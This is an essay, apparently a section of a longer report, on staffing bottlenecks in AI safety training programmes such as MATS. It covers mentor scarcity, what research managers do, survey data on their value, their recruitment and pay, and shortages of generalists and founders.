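People who think supervision is the limit can accept all these figures and reply that willing mentors may not be qualified. Kidd himself describes mentors as a "scarce group" with a "high barrier to entry", although his programme turns many volunteers away. Both can be true if few volunteers clear that barrier. Some of those rejected may be only a year or two ahead of the fellows they hoped to teach, and others may be senior people whose research agendas the advisers thought unpromising. Paying for them to mentor would add fellows, but perhaps few who would go on to do valuable research.

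The reply is a strong argument against funding all 223 places but a weaker one against a modest expansion, because MATS's accepted mentors also wanted more fellows than they got. The advisers could also be wrong about which agendas are promising. Researchers in this field disagree so much about what will work that MATS deliberately admits some mentors with middling ratings.

A second objection is that offering an hour a week for three months is much easier than taking responsibility for somebody for years, which is what employers say they lack the senior staff to do. The extension narrows this difference, since most fellows stay on for at least another six months and their mentors stay involved. But it also makes a mentor's commitments overlap. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 to expand. A mentor who took two new fellows in every cohort, three-quarters of whom stayed for six more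 months, would have between three and four fellows at any one time. Many researchers who would happily mentor one cohort might not keep this up.

More fellowship places would also make the employers' shortage worse. If MATS trained another 100 people and 75 of them found jobs in the field, as past fellows have, their employers would have 75 more juniors to supervise.

MATS could partly establish how far the volunteers could relieve either shortage, because it knows how much research and mentoring experience the rejected applicants reported. If most had already led projects and supervised people, the field has unused mentors, but if most had finished a fellowship themselves only a year earlier, it has people who would like to become mentors. MATS could also ask its advisers to rate the agenda and the mentor separately, which would show how many good supervisors it turns down because of their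 research topic.

The results of their mentees would be better evidence. Some rejected mentors presumably go on to mentor at SPAR or another programme, and somebody could follow their mentees for two or three years and compare them with MATS fellows of similar ability. More simply, MATS could use its own records to compare the fellows of mentors who averaged just above 7 with the fellows of mentors it accepted with a 5 or a 6. Stronger applicants may prefer better-known mentors, so the comparison would have to allow for the fellows' ability on arrival. If the two groups then did about equally well, MATS could lower its cut-off and use money for more places straight away. If the fellows of lower-rated mentors did much worse, most of the 223 places would have been a poor use of the money.

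## The view that research managers can extend mentors' time

A funder who can't find more good mentors could pay other people to do the parts of a mentor's job that don't need an experienced researcher. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, makes this case in MATS's description of the research manager role. He thinks the field is growing so quickly that high-quality mentoring has become a serious bottleneck, and that research managers help the field grow by easing that bottleneck.

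The view is plausible because some of the time a fellow spends with a mentor doesn't require the mentor's expertise. In an hour-long meeting, a fellow might spend ten minutes reporting on her week and ten more on a missed deadline or a disagreement with a collaborator. If a research manager has already dealt with these, the mentor can spend the full hour on the research or end the meeting after 40 minutes. Using the full hour for research benefits the fellow, but the mentor gains time for other people only if the meeting is shorter.

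### What research managers do in a week

Cameron Holmes worked as a research manager in MATS's London office in 2025, mostly with fellows in the extension, and describes the job in *About my Job*. Holmes met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week. They discussed progress and well-being, looked for flaws in planned experiments, set goals for the next week and worked out what the fellow needed from the next mentor meeting.

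Follow-up took roughly another hour per fellow, in bursts. Holmes commented on project plans, blog posts and papers, helped with applications for jobs, grants and PhDs, and sorted out problems with computing and expenses. Mentors got a summary of the meeting notes that left out anything sensitive. Holmes also lists helping fellows prepare demonstrations for their mentors and running project-management sessions.

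Fellows need different things from these meetings. Jeffrey Heninger, another MATS research manager, found that some wanted to discuss their research in detail, others wanted help with scheduling, and others mainly needed someone to talk to about the strain of an intensive programme. Research managers also deal with conflict. One fellow told Rocket and colleagues that her research manager had resolved major problems in her group.

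The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which ran a fellowship in Cambridge in 2023 on threats to humanity's survival, divided the work in a similar way. Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman of ERA estimated how long its research managers spent on each fellow:

| Task | Time per fellow |
|---|---|
| Weekly meeting | 1 hour a week |
| Preparing for the meeting | 30 minutes a week |
| Feedback on drafts and code | Up to 30 minutes a week, plus 1–2 hours at the end |
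| Discussing ideas and careers | Up to 1 hour a week |
| Chance conversations in the office | Up to 1 hour a week |
| Slack messages | Up to 30 minutes a week |

That adds up to between 1.5 and 4.5 hours a week. ERA's managers also spent two to five hours per fellow before the programme began, refining the proposal and the account of how the research would reduce risk.

The mentor keeps the decisions that depend on knowing the subject. At MATS, these include choosing the question, interpreting the results and deciding whether to endorse the fellow for the extension. ERA's mentors adjusted the project's scope, discussed specialist aspects of the research and gave feedback on the results. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, also gives each fellow weekly meetings with a mentor and weekly support from a research manager, who helps with scoping, obstacles and career plans.

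The boundary between a research manager's work and a mentor's depends on the people involved. Holmes's list of services includes "pseudo-mentorship", meaning feedback on research direction and on which experiments to run, although Holmes says this guidance comes mainly from mentors. In its current job description, *Research Manager*, MATS invites applicants to specialise in theory, engineering, management or communication. A theory specialist advises fellows on research direction, which is close to a mentor's work, while a management specialist mostly provides structure and accountability.

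Holmes thinks research managers can often help without understanding a project deeply. They can ask what the fellow should do first, whom she should work with and what she is unsure about. But Holmes warns that too much support and too little criticism early in a project can lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments. A manager who knows the project only in outline may not notice that the experiments are uninformative.

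### Why MATS keeps support apart from evaluation

Mentors decide whether to endorse their fellows for the extension, and grantmakers may later ask them how good a fellow is. A fellow who has spent three weeks on code she doesn't understand therefore has a reason to hide it from her mentor, even though he could probably help. Rocket and colleagues report that fellows hold back problems for this reason, and that some are also reluctant to ask for more of their mentor's time because it might make them look weak.

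A fellow can confide in her research manager, who doesn't make that judgement. MATS offers this support to everyone by default, so using it reveals nothing about a fellow's ability. The winter 2023–24 fellows could also take serious conflicts and mental-health problems to a community manager, whose role MATS tried to keep separate from evaluation where appropriate.

The mentor can benefit from this arrangement too. During the autumn 2023 extension, MATS tried research management with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. Every week, a staff member asked each fellow about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then sent him a report. Perez said the notes provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins, and wished MATS had started sooner. Under the older system, Scholar Support, two fellows with the same mentor could see different staff members, who rarely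 spoke to the mentor, so nobody was well placed to notice a problem both fellows had.

Reporting to the mentor also makes the research manager less of a confidant. MATS planned to summarise fellows' difficulties only with their consent, and Holmes removed sensitive material, but fellows still have to trust the manager to do this well. The manager also works for MATS, which makes the final decision about the extension. Research managers at ERA were even less separate from such decisions, since they had helped to hire the fellows they supported.

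### How many more trainees managers could allow

The earlier formula for mentoring capacity, N = M × h / s, can include research managers with one more term:

N = M × h / (s × (1 − r))

Here r is the fraction of each trainee's mentoring time that a research manager takes over from the mentor. In the earlier illustrative example, 100 mentors giving 3 hours a week each could support 200 trainees, who each need 1.5 hours. If managers take over a third of that time, each trainee needs only one hour from a mentor, and the same mentors can support 300 trainees. This would take 20 managers with 15 trainees each. Without managers, supporting the extra 100 trainees would take 50 more mentors.

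The result is sensitive to both of the new assumptions:

| Share of mentoring that managers take over | Trainees supported | Managers needed at 15 trainees each | Managers needed at 6 trainees each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 222 | 15 | 37 |
| 20% | 250 | 17 | 42 |
| One third | 300 | 20 | 50 |

Each manager makes room for c × r extra trainees, where c is the manager's caseload. If the caseload is 15 and the share r is one third, each manager adds five places. If the caseload is six and r is 10%, each manager adds 0.6 of a place, so a programme would have to hire five managers to admit three more people.

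Reported caseloads range from about 6 to 20 people per research manager. Filan puts the figure at MATS at "something like 6" fellows. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, by someone who had managed six groups in a programme called MARS, describes a three-month post with five groups of three or four mentees, or 15 to 20 people. Two part-time posts advertised in 2026 fall mostly in between. *Research Manager, AI Governance* mentions 8 to 14 fellows, and *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance* mentions 5 to 8 projects.

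A caseload of 15 is realistic for some programmes but well above the figure for MATS. At Holmes's 90 minutes per fellow, 15 fellows would take 22.5 hours a week, which leaves time for other duties. At ERA's upper estimate of 4.5 hours each, they would take 67.5 hours, which is too many to sustain. At that rate, a manager working a 40-hour week can support at most eight fellows.

Research managers often have other work. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs research fellowships, allots 0.7 of a full-time post to research management in its Built In advertisement, *Research Manager, AI Safety*. By the end, after becoming a senior manager and supervising other managers, Holmes was spending less than half the week on research management and had half as many fellows as before. If one in five managers took half a caseload for this reason, the 300 trainees in the example would need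 about 22 managers instead of 20.

### What MATS's surveys found

The most detailed figures come from the winter 2023–24 cohort, the first in which MATS mainly offered research management instead of Scholar Support. Of the 56 fellows who answered the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The totals Rocket and colleagues report imply that about 15 mentors answered the equivalent questions.

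MATS asked both groups whether they would recommend research management, how much more they had accomplished because of it, how many productive hours they had gained over the ten weeks, and what size of grant they would have valued as much as the meetings.

| Answer | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it (mean) | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.7 out of 10 |
| Net promoter score | +23 | +7 |
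| Extra work accomplished | Mean 14%, median 10% | Mean 12%, median 10% |
| Productive hours gained | Mean 21, median 10 | Mean 8.9, median 4 |
| Grant of equal value | Mean $1,711, median $1,000 | Mean $5,900, median $3,000 |

A net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, so it can range from −100 to +100. Fellows gave MATS as a whole a score of +74. The median fellow called research management a small part of the programme's value and mentorship a significant part.

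Mentors rated the support they received from research managers at 7.3 on a scale where 5 meant that time with the manager was about as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. When MATS asked whether they wanted to keep working with their research manager, all but one said yes, and that one wanted a different manager.

The dollar figures are harder to interpret. The fellows' and mentors' valuations add up to about $184,000. At six fellows per manager, the 56 fellows would have needed just over nine managers, so the valuations come to a little under $20,000 per manager. Ten weeks' pay at the lowest salary MATS now advertises in Berkeley, $130,000 a year, is $25,000. The service may still have been worth paying for, because the valuations leave out any benefit to the field and many fellows were students, to whom $1,000 is a lot of money.

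Fellows' answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Those who reported gaining time valued the meetings at the equivalent of $160 per productive hour gained, but their stipend was $30 an hour. They may have valued things other than time, such as emotional support, or they may have had little idea what the meetings were worth. It is hard for anyone to estimate how much less work they would have done without a weekly half-hour conversation.

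The surveys had no comparison group, so they don't show whether fellows with research managers did better work than similar fellows without them. MATS did ask some mentors without a research manager whether they would have liked one, and one guessed that managers would handle personal conflicts and productivity problems better than he or she did.

The summer 2023 cohort allows a rough comparison with research management. That summer, 49 of 60 fellows used Scholar Support, which was optional and seldom involved mentors. MATS reports that they spent an average of only 3.4 hours in Scholar Support meetings over the whole programme. They were as likely to recommend the service as the next cohort was to recommend research management (7.9 out of 10), and they reported gaining about as many productive hours on average, 22 compared with 21. The median value they placed on the service was a little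 lower, at $750, but the mean was much higher, at $3,705.

The two cohorts differed in other ways, so this isn't strong evidence. Still, if weekly check-ins and contact with mentors had made the support far more useful to fellows, their answers would probably have changed more. The newer system may improve on the old one mainly by helping mentors.

In a later retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS found that research managers helped more during the extension than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to work more independently. Some very independent fellows needed little support, while some junior ones didn't know how to use a manager. The evidence comes from 16 responses to one survey, 18 responses to a follow-up about five months after the programme, and interviews.

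Filan gives a higher estimate than the winter survey, saying fellows think research management helps them get 18% more done on average. With six fellows, a manager would add slightly more than one extra fellow's worth of work. Filan calls it "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers can be taken at face value. At the winter cohort's median of 10%, a manager would need ten fellows to add one fellow's worth.

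### How much of this time comes from mentors

Filan's calculation concerns how much each fellow produces, but the capacity formula depends on how much time each mentor saves. The winter mentors reported saving much less time than the figure used in the example. Their mean was 8.9 hours over ten weeks, or about 53 minutes a week. With roughly three fellows per mentor in that cohort, that is about 17 minutes a week per fellow, compared with 30 in the example. The median of four hours works out to about eight minutes.

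Putting 17 minutes into the formula gives about 245 trainees instead of 300, and eight minutes gives about 220. These figures are rough because mentors were guessing and "productive hours gained" may not mean hours of mentoring saved. They still suggest managers could increase the number of trainees by roughly 10% to 25% when mentors' time is the limit, which is useful but well short of 50%.

The saving is small partly because many mentors probably wouldn't have done the research manager's work themselves. All the mentors Rocket and colleagues asked said they could have provided some of the same value, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. Research managers therefore gave those mentors' fellows extra support but saved the mentors little time.

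The help that fellows described often fits this pattern. While talking to a research manager about what was slowing him down, one fellow realised that he was almost constantly short of sleep. Another got help setting up her cloud computing. This help may have improved the research a good deal, but few mentors would have given it. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have supported them better than the manager did.

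A manager can also replace a mentor only in work that doesn't need specialist judgement. Most ERA fellows found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their research with their mentors than with their research managers, though most got some value from both. Some fellows thought the managers were too junior. At MATS, 40% of mentors with research managers suggested that their manager could have more research experience. A manager with enough experience to take over technical decisions might save mentors much more time, but such people could often be researchers or mentors themselves.

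Adding a research manager to a project also adds communication. Suppose each mentor in the example spends 15 minutes a week reading reports from a research manager or talking to one. The 100 mentors then lose 25 of their 300 weekly hours for trainees, and can support 275 people instead of 300. The time lost per trainee is small when a mentor has three, but it grows as mentors take fewer. A manager with 15 fellows has to keep up with five mentors if each has three fellows, and with more than 12 at the 1.2 fellows per mentor that MATS announced for summer 2026.

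Managers can also create work for the people they manage. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* recounts a second-hand story about a technical manager who wanted a message from each team member every morning, another every evening and a slideshow for the weekly meeting, which made the team unhappy. The story involves only one manager, who was not a fellowship research manager, but a weekly report for a mentor still makes sense only if it saves more time than it takes to prepare.

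Good research management sometimes increases the time a mentor spends with fellows. One winter mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on the fellows' feedback. If that mentor had four fellows and every meeting lasted an hour, the switch would have increased the mentor's meeting time from one hour a week to four. The fellows presumably got better mentoring, but the mentor had less time for anyone else.

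Mentors don't necessarily use the time they save to take on new fellows. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that most mentors couldn't do so in winter 2023–24, because MATS had already given them fewer fellows than they wanted. When a research manager saved a mentor an hour, the mentor was more likely to spend it on their own research. Rocket and colleagues expected research managers to allow more fellows per mentor once MATS could afford all the places mentors asked for.

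Employers may gain more from research managers than fellowships do. In the mid-sized groups that told yams and colleagues they needed managers, a senior researcher already has to deal with a junior colleague's deadlines and disagreements, so a manager who takes these over saves the senior researcher time. Holmes left MATS to continue in research management at the British government's AI Security Institute.

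## Finding and training research managers

Research managers can extend mentors' time only if enough suitable people take the job, and Kidd thinks too few do. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) reports his view that research management is a substantial bottleneck. The job calls for some familiarity with AI safety research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience. Few people have all three, and people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves.

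Kidd said in an interview with Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS still considers mentorship the main bottleneck.

He also thinks the field gives researchers too much status compared with everyone else. Some of his operations staff had seen people look disappointed when they mentioned their jobs, and Haimes had heard a similar story. A researcher who gives up their own research to manage other people's may well get the same reaction.

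Pay could be another obstacle. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, a MATS research manager calls the salary excellent by most standards but small compared with pay at big technology companies, frontier AI labs and finance firms. MATS now pays its research managers in Berkeley between $130,000 and $180,000 a year. Anthropic's fellows, who are still in training, get $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year.

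Fellowships need a fairly small number of research managers. If 2,000 to 2,500 fellows a year each had a research manager, and each manager took ten fellows at a time for three cohorts a year, the fellowships would need 67 to 83 managers. With six fellows at a time and two cohorts a year, they would need 167 to 208. Many of these managers are already employed, so the shortage may be a few dozen people. That could still hold back a particular programme, but a modest recruitment drive might fix it.

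The evidence for the shortage comes largely from MATS. 80,000 Hours says Kidd's account matches what it hears from other leaders, but it doesn't name them. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, a guide by a former MATS research manager, reports high demand "at least at MATS". MATS knows more than most about hiring research managers, but it also benefits when more people apply.

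### Recruiting managers from outside

80,000 Hours suggests looking for project managers, people managers and executive coaches. These people already know how to manage, and hiring them doesn't take anyone away from alignment research. They mainly have to learn about the field, and many fellows also start from scratch.

Research managers can come from other fields. Holmes, for example, studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services before joining MATS. Research managers at MATS have used a game in which they divide 15 points among the main skills of the job. In *About my Job*, Holmes gives six points to managing people, four to research supervision, three to managing projects and two to life coaching. Other managers divided the points very differently.

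Holmes, an executive coach with no technical background, is not typical of the people MATS hires, though. Kidd told Haimes that most of MATS's research managers have some academic experience, and that they have often done AI safety research or worked as data scientists. Only a few were product managers. Managers from outside AI safety may still have technical experience. One in the London office has a doctorate in deep reinforcement learning and 18 years' experience as a software developer, according to MATS.

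Kidd thinks this pattern arises because people can pick up operations skills by joining a well-run organisation, whereas technical skills are harder to learn on the job. He compares the people he is looking for to technical program managers at software companies, who may write little code but must understand the engineers' work. MATS had no trouble attracting operations staff, and recently hired only 2% to 3% of applicants for those roles. But Kidd thinks research management needs a different type of person, so a surplus of operations applicants doesn't solve the problem.

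### A three-month contract for researchers

Another way to fill the posts is to have researchers take them for a few months. In May 2026, a former research manager at MARS argued that this could also help the careers of people who have done some technical safety research but don't yet have a full-time job. The former manager compared three months managing five groups with three months as a mentee in another fellowship.

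A research manager with five teams sees five projects at once and learns how different mentors work and how teams fail. A fellow doing one three-month project at a time would need 15 months to see as many projects. The manager also gets to know five mentors, often at different organisations, and can ask them for references. Having managed five teams looks good on an application for a team-lead post or a grant to start a research group.

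The fellow learns more about one research area, may finish with a first-author paper, and may get a job offer from her mentor. The former MARS manager therefore advises anyone without a first-author publication to get one before trying research management.

The proposal's author acknowledges that research managers don't advance their own research agenda, may lose momentum on projects they have already started, and can find managing people emotionally draining. The author also admits that the brief description of the fellowship option makes it seem weaker than it is, and leaves out internships and independent research.

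Seeing five projects has limited benefit because a manager who works 40 hours a week has only eight hours for each group. That comes to 96 hours over 12 weeks, while a fellow spends 480 hours on her own project. The manager learns how groups run but gets little practice at choosing experiments and finding out whether they were worth doing. Mentors' references may also be less useful for research jobs, because a mentor who has only seen someone manage a project can't say much about their research taste.

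So the contract seems better for people who want to lead a team than for those who want a first research job. The author went from managing at MARS to a research fellowship while considering a permanent move into management.

The contract could help the field even when it does little for the researcher. MATS's fellows reported a median gain of 10%, and at that rate a manager with 15 to 20 mentees would add as much work as 1.5 to 2 extra fellows. This assumes that a newcomer with five groups does as well as MATS's managers did, and that a researcher who has already published is no more productive than an average fellow.

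The author's claim that managers are scarce adds no new evidence, because it rests on Kidd's word.

Several programmes already hire for fixed terms. Pivotal Research advertised fixed-term posts for its 2025 winter fellowship at a full-time rate of £42,000 a year, with an option to extend. Principles of Intelligence sought a research manager for a fellowship of about 24 people in Cape Town in the winter of 2026–27. That contract is for four and a half to five months of full-time work and pays $6,000 to $9,000 a month, plus accommodation during the fellowship. The low end of that range is slightly below the $6,400 a month that MATS fellows will get that winter.

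Principles of Intelligence treats the contract as a trial for a permanent job, which avoids one of the main drawbacks of three-month posts. If every manager leaves after one cohort, the programme has to train replacements each time, and no manager can apply what they learned to the next cohort.

### A career ladder

MATS tries to keep its managers by promoting them. According to its December 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Research Manager*, senior managers start by leading three or four other managers. They meet each one weekly, develop the programme's methods and track fellows and projects at risk. Each team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows, or 5 to 21 per manager, depending on how much help the fellows and their mentors need.

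Promotion can come quickly. Holmes joined at the start of 2025 and became a senior manager before leaving around the end of that year. MATS also hires senior managers from outside, and in December 2025 it asked for at least three years of management experience and two in a technical industry. Exceptional applicants for ordinary research manager jobs may also start at the senior level, according to its current advertisement, on up to $200,000 a year in Berkeley or £150,000 in London.

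The main drawback of a career ladder is that it takes good managers away from fellows. Suppose five managers have ten fellows each, and one of them gives up half of hers to lead the other four. The team can then support 45 fellows instead of 50. The promotion is worthwhile if she makes the other managers at least an eighth more effective, or if it keeps her from leaving.

MATS loses experienced people even with a career ladder. Filan has left for another job after running its mentor selection for about a year and a half. Holmes left for the AI Security Institute, so the field at least kept a trained research manager. But *Advice for budding research managers* describes the job there as significantly different, so some of Holmes's experience may not have carried over.

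GovAI, an AI governance research group, has a role junior to research manager, called research management associate. Its advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* offers to consider promising applicants for the associate role if they aren't ready to be research managers, as did an earlier advertisement, *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*. The associate role widens the pool of candidates, but someone experienced has to train the associates.

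### What job advertisements show about scarcity

Employers use the title "research manager" for different jobs. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative has advertised on Built In for someone to help fellows carry out projects that the fellows and their mentors have chosen. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, wants a senior researcher who can lead an in-house team and fix experiments that have gone wrong.

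| Employer | Pay | Research experience |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $130,000–180,000 or £85,000–130,000 a year | One of several kinds of experience that count |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $100,000–145,000 a year | Substantial analytical work of one's own |
| GovAI | £83,000–105,000 a year | Preferred but not required |
| Principles of Intelligence | $6,000–9,000 a month | Experience supporting researchers, and fluency in interpretability |
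| Center for AI Safety | $170,000–260,000 a year | A strong publication record, which counts most |

The Center for AI Safety pays the most and asks for the most research ability. The higher pay would make sense if people who can both judge research and manage a team are scarcer than people who can coach fellows. It may also reflect a more senior job, since the manager there takes over much of a mentor's work.

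Employers tend to raise pay when they can't fill posts. In May 2025, MATS offered research managers in London £30 to £45 an hour, or roughly £62,000 to £94,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks. By that autumn, the range in MATS's *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)* was £85,000 to £130,000, more than a third higher. MATS was also asking for two to five years' experience instead of two, so it may have wanted more senior people. The London range hasn't changed since, although MATS has expanded to three cohorts a year. This suggests that MATS found it harder to hire in 2025 than it had expected, but not that the problem kept getting worse.

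The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative provides weaker evidence of a shortage. It advertised two research manager posts with a deadline of 31 December. A later advertisement gave a start date of May 2026 but was still up in June, when the job board labelled it "Reposted". The initiative also offered $5,000 for referring a successful candidate. It may have struggled to find people, but it was also planning to double its fellowship and quadruple its staff that year, and an organisation growing that fast will advertise repeatedly even if it fills every post. The label may only mean that someone renewed the listing.

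MATS's rolling recruitment is ambiguous for the same reason. An advertisement shows what an employer wants and what it will pay, but not how many good people applied or how long the post stayed empty. GovAI reports nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 fellowship places, but no comparable figure for its research managers. Outsiders could judge the shortage much better if a programme published how many qualified people applied for each manager's post, how many turned it down and how many weeks it took to fill.

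One case suggests that MATS hasn't always been short of candidates. *Advice for budding research managers* says its writer didn't get a job there at first but received an offer three months later. MATS had apparently found someone it was willing to employ before it had an opening.

### Learning the job

There seems to be no dedicated course for research managers in AI safety. Kidd told Haimes that the field has no good training process yet for Amplifiers, the group that includes research managers, and that he was writing about what one might look like. He thinks it could be radically different from a research fellowship, because a fellowship trains people to produce research, while a research manager helps other people do better work. Relatively few MATS fellows have gone into this kind of role. MATS's new track for founders and field-builders, launched with its autumn 2026 cohort, might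 lead more of them to do so.

For now, people mostly learn research management by doing parts of the job in other roles. *Advice for budding research managers* recommends mentoring for Algoverse's AI research programme as the best preparation, and people can do this alongside a full-time job. Algoverse has other staff for technical expertise, so its mentors manage people and projects, comment on research ideas as non-experts and give feedback on conference papers. They receive initial training, a detailed guide and weekly check-ins. The article's second choice is working as a teaching assistant at ML4Good, which gives practice in teaching, planning and career advice.

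Managers also learn from each other on the job. In MATS's London office, Holmes ran a weekly session where managers discussed anonymised accounts of difficult situations involving fellows and mentors. Pivotal has written a detailed guide that people elsewhere can use. None of these schemes has published results showing that it makes managers better at the job.

Science in general doesn't offer a ready-made alternative. Scientists who run laboratories can take leadership courses, but these are for people in charge of their own research, and a fellowship's research manager supports someone else's. O’Regan and O’Leary, in *A Structured Roadmap for implementation of RM 1 to RM 4*, set out generic job descriptions for four grades of research manager. Fellowships could borrow the idea of defined grades, but research managers in universities often handle grants, contracts and compliance, and training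 for that job would not teach anyone how to tell a fellow that her experiment is uninformative.

### Whether a research manager needs to have done good research

80,000 Hours says that people often don't need to be great researchers to be great research managers. *Advice for budding research managers*, written by someone who doesn't enjoy doing research, goes further, saying that the most important quality is wanting to help people, which seems innate, while knowledge of AI safety and management skills can be learned. Research experience also doesn't teach some of the hardest parts of the job. Avery Griffin, a former MATS research manager, says that in a 30-minute conversation a manager has to work out how a fellow is really doing, including what the fellow isn't saying.

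Other research managers think the job also requires research experience. In their recruitment post for MATS, Filan, Griffin and Heninger write that a research manager "can't simply be friendly and supportive without any technical background". They think managers need relevant knowledge and research experience to give fellows useful feedback. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative similarly says that people who have done substantial analytical work can tell a solid research plan from a vague one and suggest what to do next. The Center for AI Safety would rather teach a strong researcher to manage than hire an experienced manager with weaker research instincts, and it encourages PhD students to apply.

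This disagreement arises partly because research managers do different jobs in different places. A fellow with a good mentor already has someone to judge her research, so her manager can be useful without much technical skill. At the Center for AI Safety, judging the research is part of the manager's job. This is also partly true in the MATS extension, where managers have more scope to advise on the research.

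The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because someone can have research experience without being a great researcher. Heninger worked in plasma physics and then on the history of technology before joining MATS, and one former mentee credits him with more than doubling their productivity. This is a single comment under a post advertising the job, but it shows that a manager's research background needn't be in alignment. Even Holmes, who thinks deep technical knowledge isn't essential, says managers should understand the research landscape well enough to see where a project fits.

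An executive coach who has never done research could probably help fellows with deadlines, conflicts and sleep, but could take over less of the mentor's work. In the earlier formula, r would be close to zero, so fellows might get more done but the programme could hardly admit any more of them. A manager with research experience could raise r, and I think a few years of research in some technical field is probably enough for most fellowship posts. If so, programmes can recruit from the many physicists, data scientists and engineers who would rather work with people. If the job requires experience in alignment research, most new managers will be people who could otherwise have done that research.

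## The view that other roles are scarcer

Research management is one of several jobs outside research that AI safety organisations struggle to fill. In spring 2026 Kairos and Constellation argued that the scarcest people are generalists, who can run programmes, recruit staff, support a senior leader or manage an organisation. Others think the field most needs founders, or people who decide which projects get money. If they are right, more mentoring would mostly produce trained researchers the field can't yet use well.

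### Generalists

Kairos and Constellation based their case on two years of running training programmes and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They wrote that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applications but often only zero to five from people who are competent, know the field and share its aims. These figures are rough because they come from the two organisations' own experience and from anecdotes.

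One proposed explanation for the shortage of generalists is the lack of a training route. Each step of the usual route into research gives employers some evidence of ability, whereas an aspiring generalist typically runs a university group and then hopes to be hired. Kairos and Constellation counted about seven fellowships for people outside research, with around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 in research fellowships.

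That comparison exaggerates the gap. They estimate that only a few hundred people do this work, compared with a few thousand researchers, so the two sets of fellowships are about the same size relative to the existing workforce. Their stronger point is that the 300 places cover many different jobs. They estimate that the main options for people who want to recruit and train others for the field lead to only 5 to 10 hires a year.

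A shortage of supervisors could also explain the surplus of applicants for research jobs. Groups without enough senior staff would advertise few junior posts, and many trained people would apply for each. The figures therefore suggest that junior researchers are plentiful, but they do not show whether another generalist or another supervisor would create more jobs for them.

The number of qualified applicants depends on what employers require. Kairos and Constellation accept that experienced outsiders can handle finance, law and human resources, but think programme managers need to know the field well enough to spot good opportunities. Some employers may be too strict about this. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as operations, law and technology, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they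 had attempted. Their accounts suggest that better recruitment could find some generalists without years of training, though they can't show how many capable people employers turn away.

Kairos and Constellation's own remedy was the Generator Residency, a programme in Berkeley that ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. They spent the first few weeks developing project ideas with experienced generalists, then carried out a project alone or in a group. Some could continue for another three months. The programme therefore also depended on mentors, though most were not the senior researchers that fellowships need.

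The first cohort had 27 residents. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, Matt Handzel became chief of staff for someone starting a new organisation and spent more time on recruitment than on anything else. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and began testing workshops on managing people. Two other residents organised a three-day event for experienced professionals considering a move into the field. Hajj's project could help with the shortage of supervision, since many new managers in the field get no training.

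These descriptions are of unfinished work, and Kairos and Constellation don't appear to have published any placement results since the residency ended. They hoped to place most job-seeking residents within 12 months, so a fair test has to wait until August 2027. It would also help to know how many residents would have found similar jobs without the residency.

Kairos needs generalists itself. It reported that it had doubled in six months, planned to double again in the next six and had ten open posts. It had evidently found some of the people it needed, though doubling is easier for a small organisation. The 80,000 Hours survey gives the generalist view more independent support, since leaders found chiefs of staff among the hardest people to hire.

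### Founders

Fellowships can also train more people than existing organisations want to employ. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field gives founders too little status and support, and that this slows the growth of both research organisations and training programmes. It reports that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications to become a fellow 1.8-fold, while "deployed research talent" was growing only 1.25-fold.

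Kidd wants the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, which would take annual growth of about 33% to 78%. At 25% a year, it would grow only about sixfold. He concludes that founders and training programmes are the main constraints.

The growth rates don't establish this. Applications can rise because a programme becomes better known, and Kidd doesn't explain how he measured deployed talent. If he means the total workforce, it would grow slowly even if hiring grew quickly. For example, if a field of 1,000 people hires 100 one year and 200 the next, hiring doubles but the workforce grows by only 10% and then 18%. Slow growth could equally come from a lack of supervisors or money.

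MATS says that most of its past fellows work in the field, which is also some evidence against the idea that trained people can't find work there. But MATS is very selective, and people from other programmes may have more trouble.

One critic replied to Kidd that anyone who only wants the field to grow could work at a large existing organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb many people. The critic thought this would often be bad for the world, and also worried that new organisations would drift away from the field's main problem. Kidd answered that a great founder would do more for the field by starting a research organisation or a training programme.

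Recent grants suggest that existing non-profits can grow quickly too. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity. But Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new organisation, Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient has also launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders, and thinks many of them work at the leading AI companies.

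Founders often come from the same small group as supervisors, and many of the successful founders Kidd lists do a lot of research themselves. Suppose a senior researcher supervises three juniors at an existing organisation, then leaves to start one where she can also supervise three. Until her old employer replaces her, the field has one more organisation but no more supervised juniors. The move may still be valuable if the new group works on a neglected problem. A founder from outside research doesn't leave an existing organisation short of a supervisor, but has to recruit one for the new organisation.

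### Grant evaluators

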